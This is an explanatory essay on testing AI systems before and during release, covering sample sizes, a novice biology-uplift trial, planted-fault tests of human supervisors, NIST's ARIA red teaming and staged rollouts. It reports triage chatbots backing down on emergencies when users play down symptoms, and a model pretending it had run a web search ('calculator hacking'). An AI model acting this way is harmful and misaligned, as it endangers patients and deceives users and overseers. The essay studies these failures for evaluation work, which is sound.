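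People also behave differently when a mistake can harm them. In the medical chatbot trial by Bean and colleagues, the participants were role-playing, so a bad choice did them no harm. The company can avoid role-playing by switching on the warning for randomly chosen accounts, since those users already ask questions they care about. In a laboratory, it could pay a bonus for each right decision, but people won't be as careful for 50 cents as they are with their own tax returns.

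The control group should have whatever people would otherwise use. In a test of the warning, the control group should use the same assistant without the warning. In a test of whether a chatbot helps people, it should have no chatbot but still be able to search the web or ask a relative. Comparing two chatbots can't show whether either is better than none.

The team should choose its main outcome before it sees any data. Under *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning AI evaluations, evaluators describe in advance what would count as success, including how uncertain their estimates may be. Without such a commitment, a team that measures 20 unrelated outcomes has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect of a warning that does nothing.

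The study should last the full three months that the claim covers, because habits take time to form. Besides getting used to the warning, users may need weeks to learn which subjects the assistant gets wrong. The team should report each month separately.

### How many people it takes

For a study with two equal groups, the usual formula for the number of people in each is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\bigr]}{(p_0 - p_1)^2},$$

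where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the expected rates without and with the warning. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the effect. To detect a fall in over-reliance from 50% to 45%, the company needs about 1,560 people per group, or 1,600 with a small allowance for dropouts.

To detect the 12-point fall seen in the simulation, from 40% to 28%, the company would need a sample of only about 240 per group. If the real fall is 6 points, it would need about 1,010 per group. If the confidence check also flags only half of all wrong answers, the fall across all wrong answers would be 3 points, and the company would need about 4,100 per group.

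Collecting several decisions from each person helps, but less than collecting the same number from different people. Suppose each user gets five wrong answers, and the correlation between one user's decisions is 0.3. Those five decisions give as much information as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 2.3, decisions from different people, so detecting the fall from 50% to 45% takes about 690 users per group.

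### Novices in a real laboratory

Testing a model alone can't settle claims about what people can do with its help. Language models outperform experts on several biology benchmarks, which has raised the fear that they could help beginners make dangerous viruses. But these benchmarks don't show whether a beginner can carry out a model's advice in a lab.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of that question. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to produce isn't known to cause disease. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without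 the usual safety classifiers. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

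The models may have made a difference despite this result. If the true completion rate without them is 6.6%, the top of the interval corresponds to about 17% with them. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but the tasks turned out to be far harder. They calculated that the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The formula above gives a sample size of about 320 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

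Other results weakly suggest a modest benefit. In the cell task, 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further in 21 of 22 intermediate steps. An analysis pooling the tasks estimated that people with models succeeded 1.42 times as often on a typical task as people without them, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the registered comparison.

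The trial supports the claim that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks. It doesn't show that language models give novices no help, and it is even weaker evidence about current models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case. They also left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which could be harder than any of the tasks they tested.

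The trial also shows why duration matters, since a one-week study would have measured users' opinions of the models only when they were most favorable. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with language models came to see them as less helpful, while participants without them came to think they were missing more.

### Testing the supervisor

Many companies rely on a person to approve what an AI system does. That person needs a separate test, because they can fail even when the system behaves as it did in the laboratory.

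Rare faults are the hardest to catch. Suppose a supervisor reviews 200 actions a day and one in 500 is faulty, so the supervisor sees two faults in a working week. To measure the detection rate with 50 planted faults at that frequency, the company needs 25,000 reviews, or 25 days' work for five supervisors. It could plant a fault in every tenth action and finish after 500 reviews, but the supervisors would soon expect faults and probably catch more of them than they do at work. The slower test is worth the extra time if the supervisor is the main safeguard. It also lets the company compare detection rates in the first hour of a shift with those in the last, when people are tired.

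Supervisors also adapt to the system over time, which a test lasting one afternoon can't show. Suppose 0.2% of a system's actions are faulty and supervisors catch 80% of the faults, so 0.04% of actions are uncaught faults. A new version halves the fault rate to 0.1%. If supervisors come to trust it and catch only 50% of its faults, uncaught faults rise to 0.05% of actions, so the outcome is worse even though the system is safer.

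Simulations of large groups of agents raise the same problem more acutely. In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose an economy in which AI agents write the rules, software carries them out and humans adjudicate. Their preregistered experiment covers 50 to 1,000 agents. Anyone who simulates such an economy has to decide who or what fills the human role. A fixed language model in that role doesn't become less careful over a thousand cases, as people may when they come to trust the agents. Its results are therefore best read as an upper bound on how well human oversight would work, and only if people wouldn't catch faults that the model misses.

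A small check with real adjudicators would help if it includes enough faulty cases. Suppose a person and the model agree on 45 of 50 cases. The 95% interval for their agreement runs from about 78% to 97%, but if only five cases contain a fault, a person who approves everything would also agree with a perfect model 45 times.

### ARIA's three kinds of test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) combines several methods in its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI). In model testing, testers send an application a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people use it for an ordinary purpose.

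Five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot described in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). The applications planned meals, planned trips, or discussed television series without revealing the plot. The last task stands in for withholding private or dangerous information. The appendices (NIST, 2025) give example risk scores for three applications, from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk.

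| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The scores aren't comparable between applications, which had different models and tasks, but they are comparable within each one. Scripted prompts made the meal planner look much riskier than ordinary use did, and made the television guide look safer. A company that ran only the scripted test would not have known whether the result overstated or understated the risk.

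*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) offers three possible explanations for the meal planner's results: users missed problems that the annotators noticed, the application handles single scripted prompts badly, or the script doesn't resemble real use. The pilot can't distinguish between these explanations. The meal planner's script had only eight prompts, and the field tests involved 19 people. The paper doesn't rank the models because the method doesn't yet measure uncertainty.

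When field testers were asked whether the television guide had revealed spoilers, their answers scored 0.0 for risk, but annotators who read the field-test conversations gave a score of 3.26 for broken rules. Someone who hasn't seen a series may not recognise a spoiler, just as someone who accepts a wrong answer usually doesn't know that it is wrong. The company therefore can't measure over-reliance with a satisfaction survey and needs experts to label the answers. In the pilot's first round of annotation, however, experts could not tell whether an application had broken a rule in 111 of 741 judgments.

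ARIA's red teamers were easier to recruit than a representative sample would be. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), any US resident aged 18 or over could enter the qualifying round. Open entry suits a search for failures, but it gives no basis for estimating how often ordinary users encounter them.

In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual that sets out the elements of an ARIA evaluation. ARIA remains a research programme and, according to NIST's *ARIA Program Overview*, is not designed for operational, oversight, reporting or certification purposes. A company can therefore use its methods but can't cite an ARIA score as permission to release.

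### Triage chatbots in three countries

*SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) combines simulated users with local knowledge to test three WhatsApp chatbots: one that screens people for a breathing programme in India, one for hearing health in South Africa, and one that coaches women with diabetes in Kenya. A language model played the users, who might write in a mixture of Hindi and English or know their medicine only by its colour. The experts who run each chatbot compared the personas with samples of past conversations and asked for changes until they judged the personas representative. The simulated users then messaged the chatbot's own WhatsApp number, so the test covered the whole product.

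Over more than 5,000 turns of conversation, the chatbots showed a dangerous pattern of recognising an emergency at first, then backing down when the user played down the symptoms without adding any new facts. When a pregnant user put her vaginal bleeding down to recent sex, one chatbot agreed that it was nothing to worry about. Another accepted that a mother could wait until morning to take her child to the clinic, although the child had an ear infection, a bad headache and sensitivity to light. Both a model trained for medicine and general-purpose models did this.

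These conversations are strong evidence that the failure can occur, since it takes only one frightened person who wants reassurance. They don't show how often it occurs, because the researchers told some simulated users to minimise their symptoms. Two of the researchers also work for UserTrace, the company behind the method.

The team revised each chatbot over two to four rounds and also revised the criteria for judging it. A better score in the last round could therefore reflect a safer chatbot, a changed criterion, or a fix that works only for the scenarios that exposed the problem. Testing on new scenarios with fixed criteria would help distinguish these explanations.

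### Putting a forecast on record

In a forward test, the team records what its simulation predicts, releases the system to a few users and compares the results with the prediction. It then widens the release or stops. Recording the prediction first prevents anyone from adjusting it to fit the results.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI made such forecasts for GPT-5.4. Their method doesn't need simulated people:

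1. Take real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use another model to flag 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or deceiving the user about a tool. The share of flagged replies is the forecast.
4. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model.

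Across GPT-5.4 and two earlier releases, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times more common than others, so using the previous release's rates as predictions would probably also give a strong correlation.

For GPT-5.4, the forecast was better than assuming no change from those earlier rates for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it was no better on average. It was most useful where the new model behaved differently, and was closer for eight of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, a team can't know beforehand which kinds will change.

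The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the live product, which they think engineers can reduce. A small release would also have exposed this error, because in 20,000 replies the company would have seen about seven cases when the forecast implied none or one.

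The researchers filed their predictions in March 2026, before the release. They then improved the method and filed new predictions in April, after the release but before they looked at the results. In the test against OpenAI's existing safety prompts, the first version had no significant advantage (p = 0.13), but the revised version did (p = 0.006). Corrections made after the results were known raised the revised version's p-value to 0.047, and the researchers no longer call the test confirmatory. A strict forward test would count only the March predictions.

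The method can also miss rare misbehaviour. With about 700,000 conversations, the researchers could expect to notice a new kind only if it appeared in at least 3 of every 100,000. Because the method regenerates the model's reply but not the user's reaction, the company could use it to forecast how often the assistant will be wrong after an update, but not how many people will believe the wrong answers.

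### Widening the release

The team might halve the simulated effect of the warning, allow for error, and record a forecast that over-reliance will fall by 3 to 9 points. It then turns on the warning for 1,600 randomly chosen accounts and follows 1,600 others without it.

Suppose that, counting one wrong answer per user, over-reliance is 40% without the warning and 36% with it, a fall of 4 points with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 7.4. The warning seems to help and the result is consistent with the forecast, so the team can widen the release and keep measuring. If over-reliance had instead risen by 1 point, the interval would run from a fall of 2.4 points to a rise of 4.4. The whole forecast range would be outside that interval, and the team should stop and find out why its simulation was wrong.

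Before the release, the team should also set limits on other outcomes, such as the share of right answers that users reject. If the team checks the main result five times and declares success the first time it is significant, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 14%. Stopping early because of harm needs less caution, since an unnecessary pause usually does little damage.

Rare harms are the main reason to widen a release in steps. The table assumes that the new version seriously harms one user in 10,000 and the team would detect every case.

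| Users with the new version | Expected cases | Chance of at least one case | Upper bound on the rate if there are none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | 10 | Nearly 100% | 0.003% |

A first stage with no reported problems shows very little about such a harm. The first stage is meant to reveal common failures while few people are exposed. Each stage also has to last long enough for a harm to appear and for someone to report it.

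The team should choose accounts at random, because the employees and enthusiasts who often get new features first are poor stand-ins for everyone else. An exception is a feature whose effect spreads between people. In Biswas's simulated population, agents stopped checking because their neighbours had stopped. If 1% of accounts, chosen at random, get such a feature, hardly anyone's colleagues will have it, and the release would miss the effect. The team could release it to a few whole workplaces instead.

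For the most capable systems, the first stage begins before any customer is involved. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that tests before release do not catch a system that misbehaves during training or while its developer uses it internally. Developers of these systems need monitoring and stopping rules in place during both.

### When simulation has to come first

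Simulated patients are the only acceptable first step when a test could cause severe, permanent harm and nobody could intervene in time. For example, researchers shouldn't test whether a chatbot talks pregnant women out of emergency care by letting it advise women who need that care. Simulation must also come first when the people at risk can't give meaningful consent, as in a mental-health crisis, or when the harm would fall on people outside the study.

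AI agents with access to real systems can pose this problem too, because an unreleased agent could leak data or damage files during a test meant to forecast such harm. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the agent's tools and gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model had to pick the real run from pairs of real and simulated runs. It chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to chance, when the simulator had these resources, and 11.6% of the time without them.

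Passing the simulation doesn't justify an unsupervised release. The company with the symptom chatbot could next test it with healthy volunteers who act out symptoms, then with real patients while a clinician approves each reply before it is sent. It would let a small group use the chatbot unsupervised only after both tests, and would compare them with a group that keeps its normal access to care. Each step exposes people to a little more risk and gives better evidence about the next.

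Human studies of dangerous abilities can also be designed to limit the danger. Hong and colleagues used a harmless virus as a stand-in, gave everyone safety training, and obtained approval from an ethics board. Participants could withdraw and still be paid for the time they had spent. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts weighed the risks of publishing the results.

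Caution also has a drawback, because if the warning works, the control group goes without it for as long as testing lasts. But a company that skips the human study still runs an experiment on all its customers at once, without a control group and often without their knowledge.

### When earlier evidence expires

Evidence about an AI system applies to a particular version, audience and setting. The table lists changes that should make a team doubt its earlier findings, and the minimum testing it should repeat after each change.

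| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model in the assistant | Error rates, statistical corrections, bounds on harm | Red-teaming and a small release with a control group |
| New interface | Whether people notice the warning | A human test of the new layout |
| New user group or language | Population weights and average effects | A human sample from the new group |
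| New tools or permissions | Bounds on harm and tests of oversight | Red-teaming, planted faults and a staged release |
| New model behind the simulated users | The simulation's calibration and record of accuracy | The held-out comparison with people |
| Fewer faults, or more cases per supervisor | The supervisors' detection rate | Planted faults at the new frequency |

Some of these changes can happen during a study. In the eight weeks of the laboratory trial, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models, and participants could switch to them. The result therefore applies to a mixture of models.

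Evidence can also go out of date without an announced change. In the GPT-5 releases that Williams and colleagues examined, the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one release than between releases. Updates to the system's instructions may explain part of this. To detect this drift, the company can keep the warning off for a small random share of accounts after the full release. If over-reliance rises equally in both groups, something about the assistant or its users has changed. If the gap between the groups closes, people have probably stopped reading the warning.
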